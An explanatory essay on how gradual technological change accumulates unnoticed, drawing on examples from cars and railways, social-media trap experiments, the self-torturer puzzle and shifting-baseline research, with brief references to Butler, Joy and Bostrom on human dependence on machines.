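# Gradual and Abrupt Technological Change: How Small Steps Add Up Unnoticed, and When Course Can Still Be Corrected

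## Gradual and abrupt change: what the terms mean

Technological change is gradual when it reaches a society through many small adoptions over years, and abrupt when most of it arrives in one break that people can date. The private car is an example of gradual change. Early buyers wanted, and got, a faster way to travel than walking or taking the tram. As more households drove, shops could move to cheap land at the edge of town, employers could follow, and builders could put houses where no tram ran. Tram companies lost passengers and cut services, which gave the remaining passengers a reason to buy a car. After some decades, many towns, above all in North America, had a layout in which an adult without a car could hardly get to work or buy food. Hardly anyone had voted on that layout as a whole, though councils had voted on particular roads and car parks.

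### Driver, state and awareness

Whether the car was a fast or a slow change depends on which part of the change is considered. The *driver* is the outside pressure that changes over time, here the share of trips that people make by car. The *state* is the condition of the system under that pressure, here how far homes lie from shops and whether a person can live in the town without driving. *Awareness* is what the people living through the change know about it and where it leads. These three can change at different speeds. The number of cars in a town can rise by a few per cent a year while the last tram line closes in a single night, and the townspeople may grasp how much they depend on driving only when a fuel shortage empties the roads.

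"Gradual" is also ambiguous. It can mean slow or in small steps, and small steps can come quickly. A company that updates a program every week changes it in small steps, yet after two years the program may do a completely different job. Whether a change is slow also depends on who has to respond to it. Ten years is a long time for someone choosing a telephone, but a short time for a school system whose teachers have forty-year careers.

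| Driver | State | Example | When people tend to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | Car use spreads; homes and shops move apart | Late, since each year looks much like the last |
| Slow | Sudden | Temperature and nutrients in a lake shift over years; the plankton then jump to a new level | At the jump, when the pressure has already built up |
| Sudden (an invention) | Slow | Bell patents the telephone in 1876; most American households have one only after the Second World War | At once for the invention, late for its social effects |
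| Sudden | Sudden | Engineers close a dam; the valley behind it floods | At once |

### Thresholds and critical transitions

Most of the alarm about slow change concerns the second row of the table, where little seems to happen and then a great deal does. The usual explanation is a threshold, or tipping point, which is a level of the driver or of the system's state beyond which the system moves to a different condition by itself. Feedback inside the system then drives the change, which until that point depended on outside pressure. For example, a tram line that has lost too many passengers to pay for a usable timetable may keep losing them even if nobody buys another car, because each cut in service drives more riders away.

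A critical transition is a sudden shift to another stable condition when a slowly changing driver crosses a threshold. Ecologists have studied such shifts most closely in lakes. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) lists the evidence needed to infer one. The record over time should show an abrupt shift, caused by self-reinforcing feedback in response to a driver that rose only gradually. The measurements should cluster around two or more separate levels. The system should also show hysteresis, which means that the driver must fall further to undo the shift than it rose to cause it.

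Sudden change can also happen in ways that meet only some of these conditions. The driver itself may jump, causing the state to jump too. A random shock may push the system into a different state while the driver stays the same. Or the state may respond very steeply, but continuously, once the driver reaches a certain range. As the driver increases, this last case looks much like a critical transition, but it has no hysteresis, so reducing the driver returns the system to its old state along the same path.

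True critical transitions are fairly rare even in lakes, the textbook example. O'Brien and colleagues took long monitoring records from nine lakes and analysed the phytoplankton (drifting algae and the like) separately from the zooplankton (small animals, many of which graze on the phytoplankton). They classified four of the eighteen resulting cases as critical transitions, including the phytoplankton of Lake Kinneret in Israel. No lake had critical transitions in both groups. The count may be somewhat low, since hysteresis shows up in a record only if the driver eased at some point, and the researchers stress that observation alone can suggest a mechanism but not confirm it. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about applying the analogy to societies. Anyone who expects slow pressure on a society to end in a sudden, lasting jump needs an argument specific to that society, because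 the general theory of thresholds does not provide one.

### Ways back

A change is reversible if people can restore the earlier condition with about as much money, time and conflict as the change itself took. A city that lets cars into a market square can keep them out again within a week by putting up bollards. A change is hard to reverse if restoring the earlier condition is possible but would take far more money, time or conflict than the change did. A city can tear up tram rails quickly, but to lay them again it must buy land, move pipes and persuade people whose daily lives now depend on cars. The point of no return is the moment after which no available action can restore the earlier condition in any useful time. An unrecorded language has passed this point once its last fluent speaker dies.

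The word "available" in the last definition means that the point can move, because a new technique may bring back what seemed lost, and the loss of a skill may make a once-easy repair impossible. "Useful time" depends on who is waiting. A forest that regrows in three hundred years has recovered from a forester's point of view, but not for the village that lived off it.

The point of no return is also easy to confuse with the threshold, but the two are different and either can come first. A ship that needs two kilometres to stop is past its point of no return when it is one kilometre from the rocks, even though nothing has happened yet. In other systems, people can cross a threshold and still get back if they act before the new condition has settled.

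The danger of a change therefore depends less on its speed than on whether people notice it and whether they can still correct it once they do. The families in the flooded valley noticed at once, but that did not help them. A change that everyone misses for years may do little harm if it is easy to undo.

### The worry before the present debate

People have feared a slow surrender to machines for at least a century and a half. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, described machinery as a new kingdom of life that had descended from the lever and was developing far faster than animals or plants. He argued that people were breeding the machines, making them more capable every day because it benefited people to do so, and that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought the machines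 would probably treat people well, since they would need people to feed and repair them, and that people might even be better off as domestic animals than in their "present wild state".

Butler ends the letter, which is at least half a joke, by demanding that every machine be destroyed. If this is impossible, he argues, that proves "the mischief is already done". This is an early statement of a point of no return, but the inference is hasty. People cannot give up farming either, yet few would say this makes them slaves to their crops. People who cannot abandon a whole class of tools may still be able to change, restrict or replace particular ones. Butler's own account also weakens his conclusion, because in it machines depend on people as much as people depend on machines.

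In *Erewhon* (1872), a novel he had begun nine years earlier with the newspaper letter, Butler imagined a country that had gone back. The Erewhonians have destroyed all machinery that had been in use for less than 271 years, a cutoff reached by compromise, and have forbidden new inventions. The civil war that accompanied the reversal is said to have killed half the population. In the terms used above, the dependence was costly to reverse, but the country had not passed the point of no return.

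E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) is about habit rather than power, which was Butler's subject. Forster's characters live alone in small hexagonal rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies air, light, music and conversation. Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster’s ‘The Machine Stops’* (2021) describes how they respond when the Machine begins to fail. Vashti, who lectures on music, hears flaws in the recordings and complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which says only that it will forward the complaint in its turn. Others get the same reply. After a while people stop minding the spoiled music, the bad poetry and the smelly bath water, having long since settled for "good enough" in everything else.

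The story is useful because its people notice every defect, at least at first. They get used to the defects only after they fail to get them repaired. Their only means of repair is a committee that repairs nothing and eventually admits that its Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. Psychologists and ecologists would now speak of a shifting baseline, a standard of comparison that moves along with the change. Forster dates the collapse from a small event, the night the beds fail to appear.

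The American political theorist Langdon Winner named this worry "technological somnambulism", or sleepwalking, in the 1980s. In the essay "Technologies as Forms of Life", Winner traced it partly to a habit of thinking of tools as things that people pick up, use and put down again. On that view, the only question worth asking about a tool is whether a given use of it is good or bad. But a widely used technology, such as the car, changes routines, roles and expectations for everyone, including people who don't use it. Winner compared the process to signing a series of social contracts and reading the terms afterwards. This claim is more about attention than machines, and it is hopeful by the standards of this literature because people can start paying attention.

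Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was less sure of that. His article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" appeared in *Wired* in 2000, and its best-known passage on dependence quotes Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed three people with mail bombs. Joy had come across the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and he found some merit in the reasoning while condemning the man. Kaczynski argued, roughly, that people would never hand all power to machines on purpose, and that the machines would not need to seize it. As decisions grew more complex and machines made them better, people would let the machines make more and more of them, until switching the machines off would amount to suicide. None of the steps would look foolish at the time. Joy himself mostly feared self-replicating technologies that could do enormous damage quickly, so the article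 covers both a gradual danger and an abrupt one.

In "Existential Risks" (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified the ways humanity might lose its future. His categories include "bangs", sudden disasters that cause extinction, and "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation arises and then drifts, gradually but irrevocably, away from nearly everything people value. The fact that a drift is gradual is no reason to think it irrevocable; if anything, a slow drift should leave more chances to change course. Someone who fears a whimper therefore has to explain what would prevent correction at each stage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) tries to do this for AI.

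### The boiling frog

Real frogs don't behave like the one in the story that usually accompanies these arguments, which leaps out of hot water but sits still in cool water that is slowly brought to the boil. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz heated frogs in water and found that an intact frog tried to escape at about 25 °C, while one with its brain removed stayed put. Victor Hutchison, a University of Oklahoma zoologist who studied heat tolerance in amphibians, reported that frogs in water that warms by about one degree a minute become increasingly active and jump out if they can.

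A more careful test used a dry container. Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho (2020), in *Effects of dehydration on thermoregulatory behavior and thermal tolerance limits*, put young bullfrogs one at a time into a metal cylinder with a heating element around it and a half-open lid that was easy to push aside. All fifteen fully hydrated frogs left, at an average body temperature of 35.9 °C. Across all the frogs that got out, the rate of heating, which ranged from 0.17 to 0.87 °C a minute, made no difference to the temperature at which they left. A separate group of hydrated frogs lost the ability to turn themselves over at 36.8 °C on average, less than one degree above the average temperature at which the hydrated frogs had left.

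Some older experiments suggested otherwise. In 1875 Carl Fratscher warmed frogs in water by only about 0.12 °C a minute and reported that they stayed until they stopped breathing. The bullfrog experiment used only faster heating, so it does not strictly refute his result, and *Heat-Induced Hatching* (2025), a study of treefrog embryos, notes that biologists still know little about how the speed of warming affects the point at which animals flee. But the evidence is good enough to say that healthy frogs escape ordinary slow heating. The boiling frog is a figure of speech and does not support any claim about how people respond to slow change.

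In the bullfrog experiment, Guevara-Molina and colleagues dried one group of fifteen frogs to 80 per cent of their fully hydrated weight before the heating began. Eight of them stayed in the cylinder and died, although they could still move.

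## How sensible small steps add up to an outcome nobody chose

In the 1950s the train was the only way in and out of Ithaca, a university town in upstate New York, that worked in all weather. It was slow and uncomfortable, so people who could drive, fly or take the bus did so on fine days and took the train only in bad weather. The railway's revenue was too low to pay for running the service on those bad days. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road*, it closed the passenger line in May 1959, to the dismay of the people who had been travelling by other means.

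In a 1966 essay, the Cornell economist Alfred Kahn gave the name "the tyranny of small decisions" to a series of small, reasonable choices that together bring about a large change. The people who made those choices might well have rejected the change if asked about it directly.

### The ticket and the line

Each traveller chooses how to make one trip, but the railway had to make one more or less permanent choice about all trips. Somebody who takes the bus on a Tuesday assumes that the train will still be there on Friday, and she is right that her own fare won't change that, since no railway closes a line for want of one ticket. But the railway has to decide based on everyone's fares together. In Kahn's terms, choosing the bus is also a vote for losing the train, though the people who cast it assume they will keep the train. The railway sold only individual trips, so travellers had no way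 to pay for what they would miss, which was having a train they could count on.

Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, and each values having the line at $60 a year, mostly for the days when nothing else runs. The railway needs $40,000 a year to keep the line open, and the residents together value it at $60,000, so it is worth keeping. A charge of $40 per resident would pay for it and leave everyone $20 better off. But if each resident takes only two trips a year, in the worst weather, at $5 a ticket, the railway collects $10,000 and closes the line. It could try charging $20 on snowy days, but some passengers would then wait until the snow cleared, and residents who did not travel in that year's snow would still pay nothing, even though they too valued being able to.

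A resident who takes the bus because it saves her a dollar isn't careless either. Say that one lost fare raises the chance of closure by one in ten thousand. Closure would cost her $60, so her expected loss is 0.6 cents, and it would be odd to give up a dollar to avoid that. For residents and railway together, closure would lose $60,000 of value and save $40,000 of cost, a net loss of $20,000. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of that is an expected loss of $2, so the bus ride saves her $1 but costs everyone together $2. If enough people take enough such rides, the line closes.

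As a test for the real railway, Kahn proposed that each person in the towns it served ask themselves how much they would have pledged each year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. If the pledges came to more than people spent on fares, the closure was to that extent a market failure. Kahn thought the pledges would have been higher, but his only evidence was introspection, and nobody seems to have asked other Ithaca residents. Their answers matter because people can be sorry to lose something that was not worth its cost. If the 1,000 residents in the example had valued the line at $30 each, they might have been just as upset when it closed, and closing it would still have been right.

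Residents also have reasons not to make a real pledge. One who expects her neighbours to pay can keep her $40 and ride anyway, and one who expects them not to pay would waste her money. The town could prevent the waste by making the pledges conditional, collecting nothing unless enough people sign, but some residents could still ride free. If each pledge is $50, 800 signatures are enough, and every resident would prefer to be one of the 200 who don't sign. Towns usually solve this with a tax.

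William Odum, an ecologist at the University of Virginia, applied the idea to land and water in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982). He pointed to the coastal marshes of Connecticut and Massachusetts, almost half of which disappeared between 1950 and 1970. Nobody planned this loss, but hundreds of small tracts were converted one after another. In the Florida Everglades, people added drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells for Miami's drinking water one at a time. None of them chose to cut the flow of water into the national park or to make its fires hotter, and Odum could not see how anyone would reverse the result. He supposed that the public, if asked, would probably have voted to keep the marshes. That is plausible, but no such vote took place, so it remains a guess, like Kahn's answer about the railway.

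### Putting a price on everyone leaving

Economists have since found a way to ask people the large question and attach money to the answer. In the summer of 2023 Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked users of TikTok or Instagram to put a price on four weeks without the app, under three conditions:

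- The student leaves alone, and everyone else at the university stays.
- The student leaves after the researchers have offered all the other participating students money to leave too.
- All participating students leave together, the respondent included. Here the respondent could either ask for money or give up money to make it happen.

The researchers used a standard method to give students a reason to answer honestly. A computer draws a sum of money. If a student's lowest acceptable price is below that sum, she may get the whole sum for leaving. If her price is higher, she gets no offer. Overstating her price doesn't raise the sum drawn, and it could make her miss an offer worth taking. The researchers also told students that they would carry out the mass departure at a university only if they could recruit two-thirds of its students.

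| Average among current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to be paid to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Asked to be paid to leave when others had offers too | $39 | $37 |
| Would pay for everyone to leave together | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who put a negative value on the app's existence | 60% | 46% |

The students' other answers suggest that much of the $55 a user wants for giving up TikTok for a month reflects something other than enjoyment. Let *u*(1, *X*) be how well off a user is when a share *X* of the others also use the app, and *u*(0, *X*) how well off she would be as the one who stays out, with a world without the app set at zero. The price she wants for leaving alone is then *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*), while the value of the app's existence to her is *u*(1, *X*). She is in a trap if *u*(1, *X*) is below zero but *u*(0, *X*) is lower still. For the average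 TikTok user, *u*(1, *X*) is −$24 and the difference is $55, so *u*(0, *X*) is −$79. Compared with a world without TikTok, she is $24 worse off if she stays and $79 worse off if she leaves alone, so she stays. The same calculation for Instagram gives −$6 and −$53.

Economists who measure what consumers gain from a product usually set *u*(0, *X*) at zero, which assumes that other people's use doesn't affect those who abstain. That is reasonable for a toaster, and it seems reasonable for navigation apps too. Bursztyn and colleagues repeated their experiment with navigation apps to check that students weren't simply expressing a dislike of technology companies or responding to the wording. The students put a large positive value on the apps' existence. *Product market traps in social media*, a later policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports that only 5 per cent of respondents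 would rather live in a world without navigation apps. When the researchers asked TikTok and Instagram users why they stayed on a platform they wished didn't exist, the most common answer was the fear of missing out.

The evidence that some users are trapped is much stronger than the evidence for how many. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users were willing to take part. Those who refused probably liked the apps more, since 39 per cent of the Instagram refusers said they would prefer a world without it, against 57 per cent of the participants. The two ways of asking also gave different results. Sixty per cent of TikTok users put a negative dollar value on its existence, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it when asked outright. For Instagram, the direct question gave the higher figure, 57 per cent against 46 per cent. The average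 of $6 for Instagram is small, and everyone in the sample was a student answering during the summer break.

The experiment probably understates the trap, because students put the chance that the mass departure from Instagram would really happen at about 45 per cent, and those who thought it likelier put a more negative value on the platform's existence. The experiment is good evidence that a large minority of student users, perhaps a majority on TikTok, would be glad to leave if the others left too. It does not show whether social media does more harm than good in the population at large.

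Donaldson (2026), in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks they would rather leave*, describes a model by the economists Robert Akerlof, Richard Holden and DJ Thornton that explains how such a network gets started. In the model, a few "instigators", who gain from being seen, join first, which makes staying out worse for "resistors", who dislike the platform.

In an invented example, ten friends are deciding whether to join an app, and each one who joins makes staying out $2 worse for those still out. The first friend likes the app and values it at $5. The others dislike using it, the second by $1, the third by $3, the fourth by $5, and so on up to the tenth, who dislikes it by $17. After the first joins, staying out would cost the second friend $2 and joining would cost $1, so the second joins. Staying out would now cost the third friend $4 and joining would cost $3, so the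 third joins too. Each of the rest joins in turn for the same $1 saving. At the end, the first friend is $5 better off than if nobody had joined, the other nine are $81 worse off in total, and none of the ten would gain by being the only one to leave.

The case also shows why a modest tax may fail, as Akerlof, Holden and Thornton warn. Economists usually recommend charging each user for the harm her use does to others. But once all ten friends are in, an extra member would harm nobody outside, so that rule sets the charge at zero. A charge of $1.50 would work. The tenth friend would leave, which would make leaving worthwhile for the ninth, and so on down to the one who likes it. To break up a bad network, a government therefore has to set the charge high enough to make members leave, or ban the network.

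### The self-torturer

A person can also reach an outcome of this kind alone, without the other people who make the railway and the app go wrong. The philosopher Warren Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. *Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011) describes the device as having 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000, each raising the current by so little that he cannot tell it from the one before. He can tell apart settings that are far enough from each other, and some of the high ones are excruciating. Once a week he may try out all the settings, but he must then return to the one he was on and decide whether to go up by one. If he goes up, he gets $10,000 to keep, but he can never go back down.

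In the first week he compares setting 0 with setting 1. They feel the same, and setting 1 comes with $10,000, so he goes up. In the second week he compares 1 with 2, which also feel the same, and goes up again. Going up looks just as good at settings 500 and 999. After 1,000 weeks, or about nineteen years, he has $10 million and is in agony, and he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

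His trouble is that his preferences are circular. He prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. Most theories of rational choice rule this out because they assume that preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers B to A and C to B also prefers C to A. He has made no mistake about the facts, since he knew from the first week what setting 1,000 felt like. Nor is he impatient or weak-willed, since he never decides to stop and then fails to.

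On the usual view of how to pursue one's ends rationally, it is irrational to give up something one would prefer to have, all things considered. Chrisoula Andreou, a philosopher at the University of Utah, explains what follows from this in *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. At every setting from 0 to 999, the man would rather stop one setting higher, and he can, so it would be irrational to stop at any of them.

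Quinn thought that most people are in this position in one way or another. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), he mentions eating, smoking and "pleasurable moments of idleness", which can add up to a wasted life. These examples fit the puzzle less closely, because a smoker may be addicted, and may want to stop today and fail. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, conclude from an experiment that addiction drives about a third of social media use. An addicted user resembles the self-torturer in that her many choices add up to a poor result. But her trouble is at least partly a lack of self-control, whereas the self-torturer has plenty of it and never finds an occasion to use it.

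### Where to stop

Quinn's answer was that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point before he begins and keep to it. To find one, he can compare settings far enough apart for him to feel the difference. If he compares every hundredth setting, for example, each move up brings $1 million and noticeably more pain. He might find that the third million is worth the added pain but the fourth is not, and so decide to stop at 300.

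When he reaches 300, moving to 301 would feel no different and would pay him $10,000. He may also notice that 290 or 310 would have done as well as 300. Whether he may now change his mind depends on when it is rational to revise a plan. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, treats the conditions for rationally revising an earlier intention as one of three approaches to the puzzle. A good reason to revise a plan is usually new information, and he has none. He knew when he made the plan that 301 would feel like 300 and that he would be paid for moving to it, and he knows that the same reasoning will be available at 302. This seems a fair defence of keeping to the plan, though it means giving up the rule that a person should always take what he prefers at the time.

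Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, philosophers at the University of Toronto, argue that the mistake is to judge each step on its own. The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do* (2009), reporting on a talk by Tenenbaum, describes the orthodox view that the man should prefer the higher of any two neighbouring settings. But he also has a vague longer-term aim, roughly to live without serious pain. No single step takes him from a life without serious pain to a life with it, just as no single free afternoon stops a student from finishing a thesis, though enough of them will. On this account he may go up at any particular early setting, and there is no exact setting at which he has to stop, but he must stop before the pain defeats his aim. If he doesn't, he has acted irrationally over the whole series, even though nobody can name the week in which he did so.

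This describes the predicament well, perhaps better than Quinn's account does, because it explains why the choice between 290 and 310 doesn't matter. It is less help to the man when he decides each week whether to take another step, because he can tell himself every time that the step is permitted, and be right for a long time. In practice he will probably need a stopping point like Quinn's, even if he could rationally do without one.

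Douglas Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do*, makes a related argument that departs from fewer of Quinn's assumptions. He grants that, by the man's own preferences, going up is better every time than not going up, but denies that it follows that the man ought to go up every time. The argument for reaching 1,000 depends on this inference from "better than the alternative" to "what he ought to do", which is so natural that it is easy to overlook.

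A more radical reply is that the case as described is impossible. Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore argued in 2006 that the steps cannot all be indistinguishable to a man who can compare any two settings. He can tell 1,000 from 0 but not 1 from 0, so there must be a lowest setting that he can tell from 0, say 40. Setting 39 feels the same as 0 and setting 40 does not, so he can tell 39 from 40 by comparing each with 0. The step from 39 to 40 therefore leaves him worse off in a way he can detect, even though the two settings feel alike side by side.

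The self-torturer might accept this and say that the added harm at that step is tiny and still well worth $10,000. Voorhoeve and Binmore reply that he is now treating similar things as if they were the same, which is a sensible shortcut for most decisions but a bad one when he repeats it a thousand times and ends up in agony. Arithmetic supports them. If the pain at 1,000 is worse for him than losing $10 million, and the total harm is the sum of the harms of the steps, then at least one of the thousand steps must be worse for him than losing $10,000, and he ought not to take it.

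The argument works if his pain can be added up in this way. Defenders of the puzzle deny that it can, which is not absurd, since few people could say what one more imperceptible bit of current is worth to them. Sensation also varies more than the argument allows, so he might be able to tell 40 from 0 one day and not the next. But averaging over many trials would remove much of that variation, and Voorhoeve and Binmore seem to be right that in most practical cases the small harms can be found. For example, a smoker who cannot feel the effect of one cigarette can estimate it by looking up the harm from smoking twenty a day and dividing by the number of cigarettes smoked.

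### Coordination or a plan

*Self torture and group beneficence* (1997), by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, connects the self-torturer to an older puzzle in moral philosophy about acts that each do an imperceptible amount of harm or good to many people. The structure is much the same if a thousand strangers each turn the dial once, and each can truthfully say that the man on the device felt no difference from their turn. Arntzenius and McCarthy think that Quinn's argument contains a mistake, and that finding it also helps in thinking about the harms done by groups.

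In a 2006 article, Andreou used the puzzle to show that environmental damage can happen without any conflict of interest. People usually explain such damage by conflicts, as when each fisherman gains from his own catch and shares the loss with all the others. But imagine a community that decides as one, wants the same things, and shares every benefit and harm. It approves a factory because everyone would like to have the products and the emissions will make no noticeable difference to anyone's health. It then considers another factory on the same terms. The community can end up poisoning itself this way, for the same reason that the self-torturer goes up to 1,000.

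Odum's suggested remedy for the marshes was to strengthen the higher levels of government. A state agency can consider all the marshes at once, which a thousand landowners cannot do. But if it decides on one permit at a time, it is in the self-torturer's position, just as the landowners were. Odum himself observed that planners and politicians find it much easier to rule on a single tract than to make a plan for a whole region.

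A remedy for one case may therefore be useless in the other. The residents of Ithaca needed a way to act together, such as a tax or a pledge that bound everyone, because one resident who decided alone to take the train would have achieved almost nothing. The students who would pay to be rid of TikTok also need a way to act together, and so may companies that adopt AI mainly because their rivals have. The self-torturer has nobody else to make an agreement with, so he needs to set a limit in advance that he can keep to, as a government does when it caps the total catch before the fishing season opens.

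One way to tell whether a bad outcome comes from poor coordination or from the lack of a plan is to imagine that a single person made all the choices and bore all the consequences. The outcome would disappear if the problem was coordination, but would still happen if the problem was the lack of a plan. Many real situations involve both. A student who persuaded the entire campus to leave TikTok for a month might still pick up her phone fifty times a day out of habit.

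### When small choices turn out well

People are glad to have most of what they have built up through small choices. Nobody designed the English language, and few people wish a committee had. Shops stock what customers keep buying, and footpaths appear where people walk. A result is not bad just because no one voted on it, since that is true of nearly everything.

Kahn would have agreed. Eleven years after his essay on the railway, he became chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines' fares and routes, and led its gradual abolition. In *A Grateful Response and Supplement* (2008), he conceded that competition had raised the share of seats filled by 25 to 30 percentage points, and that the crowding was "sometimes intolerable". He thought this well worth it, because regulation had never let travellers of modest means choose a cheap seat over a comfortable one.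 Even with oil at $140 a barrel and the best years of cheap flying over, he had no doubt that passengers would do better under competition than if the old controls returned. Roger Noll, in *Alfred E. Kahn, 1917–2010*, says that Kahn regarded markets as imperfect throughout his career, but also thought that policies meant to improve them often made things worse.

Small choices go wrong as they did with the railway when they harm people outside the bargain, particularly by removing an alternative or making it more painful to abstain. A resident who takes the bus affects whether her neighbours will have a train, and the bus fare doesn't reflect that effect. An airline passenger who picks a cheap, cramped seat bears most of the consequences herself. Kahn remained unsure about releasing bus, cable television and telephone companies from the duty to serve everyone at all hours. People value those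 services, like the train, partly because they are available.

The self-torturer's steps affect only himself, so something else must be wrong with them. One problem is that the early steps are a poor guide to the later ones. The first hundred bring him money without pain, and if he judged by those alone, he would expect the same of the rest. The other problem is that he can never turn the dial back. If he could, there would be no puzzle, because he could go up to 1,000, collect his $10 million, and return to 0 the same afternoon. When people can easily undo a series of small steps, they can find out by trial how far they want to go, which is probably why so many such series turn out well.

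The car is a harder case. Living Economics imagines a visitor from outer space who offers people of 75 years ago a machine that would give each of them the power of 200 horses, but would also bring 40,000 deaths a year, decaying inner cities, endless commuting and global warming. The example shows that nobody ever had to decide on the whole. It shows less clearly that the whole was a mistake, since many people would have taken the offer, and some who live far from a town would take it today. The offer is also all or nothing, whereas real towns could have had cars with lower speed limits, or cars and trams together, and some did. It is better to ask whether people would have paid to keep something the car displaced, as in Kahn's test for the train, than whether they would have refused the car altogether.

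By then they would have had to remember what the town was like with trams, whereas Quinn's man can turn the dial to 0 every week and feel exactly what he has given up.

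## Why people miss slow change

Someone who moves to a town after its trams have stopped running doesn't experience their loss. When she later judges how easy it is to get around, she compares the town with how it was when she arrived, already full of cars. That is her *baseline*, and when baselines shift along with a change, the change looks small however far it has gone.

### What each generation starts from

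According to Undark's *Looking More Deeply Into the Past to Gauge the Planet's Future* (2020), Daniel Pauly, a fisheries scientist at the University of British Columbia, described in 1995 how his colleagues tended to compare fish stocks with those at the start of their own careers. Because the stocks were shrinking, each new generation of scientists started from a lower level and generally accepted it as natural. Pauly called this "shifting baseline syndrome", and its result "a gradual accommodation of the creeping disappearance of resource species".

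Suppose a stock shrinks by 2 per cent a year. Over a thirty-year career, a scientist sees it fall by about 45 per cent. Over three such careers in a row, the stock falls by 84 per cent, but each scientist sees a fall of only about 45 per cent, and one who doesn't read old records has no reason to suspect a larger fall.

H. C. Dannevig, an Australian fisheries official, came close to the idea of shifting baselines in 1903. *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* (Alleway, Klein and colleagues, 2023) describes how he studied fishers' answers about whether the supply of Murray cod was the "same as before" or "falling off". The answers changed steadily with the fishers' age, and Dannevig took this as a sign of the trend in the cod supply.

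However, a difference between what old and young people report doesn't prove that anyone has forgotten anything. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey in the Gulf of California in which the oldest fishermen reported declines at four times as many fishing sites as the youngest. Nobody compared their answers with fish counts, so the survey mainly showed that the older men had lived through more.

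In 2009 Sarah Papworth and colleagues proposed that something counts as a shifting baseline only if the system has really changed and the changes people report are consistent with measurements. They also separated two kinds of forgetting. In *generational amnesia*, younger people know the present as well as anyone but don't know what came before them, because nobody has told them. In *personal amnesia*, people who lived through a change describe the present correctly but believe things were always like this. Older people can help remedy generational amnesia by passing on what they remember, but not if they have forgotten the change themselves. Papworth's test covered a small area and relied on a short run of bird counts.

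In 2018, Jones and colleagues surveyed 330 people in south-east England about ten bird species, including the blue tit, the house sparrow and the cuckoo. Each person ranked the species they recognised by abundance, once for the present and once for the year they turned 18. The researchers compared both rankings with bird counts for the person's county, using records that went back to 1966. A score of 1 meant that a ranking matched the counts perfectly, and a score of 0 meant that it was unrelated to them.

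Younger and older people ranked today's birds about equally well. Older people were better at ranking the birds of the year they turned 18, even though they had to think back further and more had changed since. The score for that year rose by 0.007 with each year of age, or 0.28 over forty years. Older people were also more concerned about the house sparrow, whose numbers in England fell by 70 per cent between 1977 and 2016. Each extra year of age raised the odds of giving the sparrow a higher conservation priority by 3.6 per cent. At that rate, someone thirty years older has nearly three times the odds.

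The result fits generational amnesia, but it isn't quite what Pauly described. People were asked about their own youth, so a 25-year-old was recalling the birds of seven years earlier, not the sparrows of 1977. The survey found that younger people remember their recent past less accurately than older people remember a distant one. When asked only whether each species had increased, declined or stayed the same, older people did no better than younger ones.

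Personal amnesia was rare in the bird survey. Jones's doctoral thesis, *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2021), reports that 37 of the 199 people who had lived in the region at both dates gave the same ranking for both. Only four of those 37 also ranked today's birds correctly, which the definition of personal amnesia requires. Four is probably an undercount, because a single mistake about today's birds rules a person out.

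Pauly was writing about professionals, and the evidence that they have the syndrome is even weaker. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2021) reports interviews with 44 professionals and volunteers who manage or monitor birds in England. More and less experienced people did not differ significantly in how many birds they thought there were, how many there could be, or how many they would aim for. The sample was small, but the researchers calculated that the differences they found would hardly matter in practice even if a larger study confirmed them. The reason may be that people who work with birds have better records to hand.

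In *Species changes are being misperceived*, Munteanu, Sousa-Silva and colleagues asked people in Germany's Black Forest how eight kinds of tree and ten species of bird had changed since the respondents were 18. The answers were wrong in 66 per cent of cases. The most common mistake was to report no change when the records showed one. But the scoring was strict. A kind of tree whose area had grown by 6 per cent counted as having changed, and people who saw a change but misjudged its size counted as wrong.

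Pauly's one-page paper had been cited 1,560 times by March 2023, but as Alleway and colleagues observe, there is still little evidence on why whole groups shift their baselines without noticing. Soga and Gaston (2018), in *Shifting baseline syndrome*, propose that the process reinforces itself: people who accept a poorer environment do less to protect it, and the further decline gives the next generation a lower starting point. The proposal is plausible, but field tests so far have mostly measured what individuals remember about birds.

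### Used to it in five years

A baseline can also move within one person's life, much faster than one generation replaces another. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) measured how long Americans keep talking about unusual weather. The researchers collected all 2.18 billion Twitter posts with a location in the continental United States from March 2014 to November 2016. They counted the posts that mentioned the weather in each county each week and compared the counts with the temperature.

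People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and the time of year. But when a county had had the same unusual cold for more than five years in a row, the extra posts stopped. From the pattern of the decline, the researchers estimated that people seemed to be comparing the weather with roughly an average of the temperatures from two to eight years earlier, with the years from two to four back counting most.

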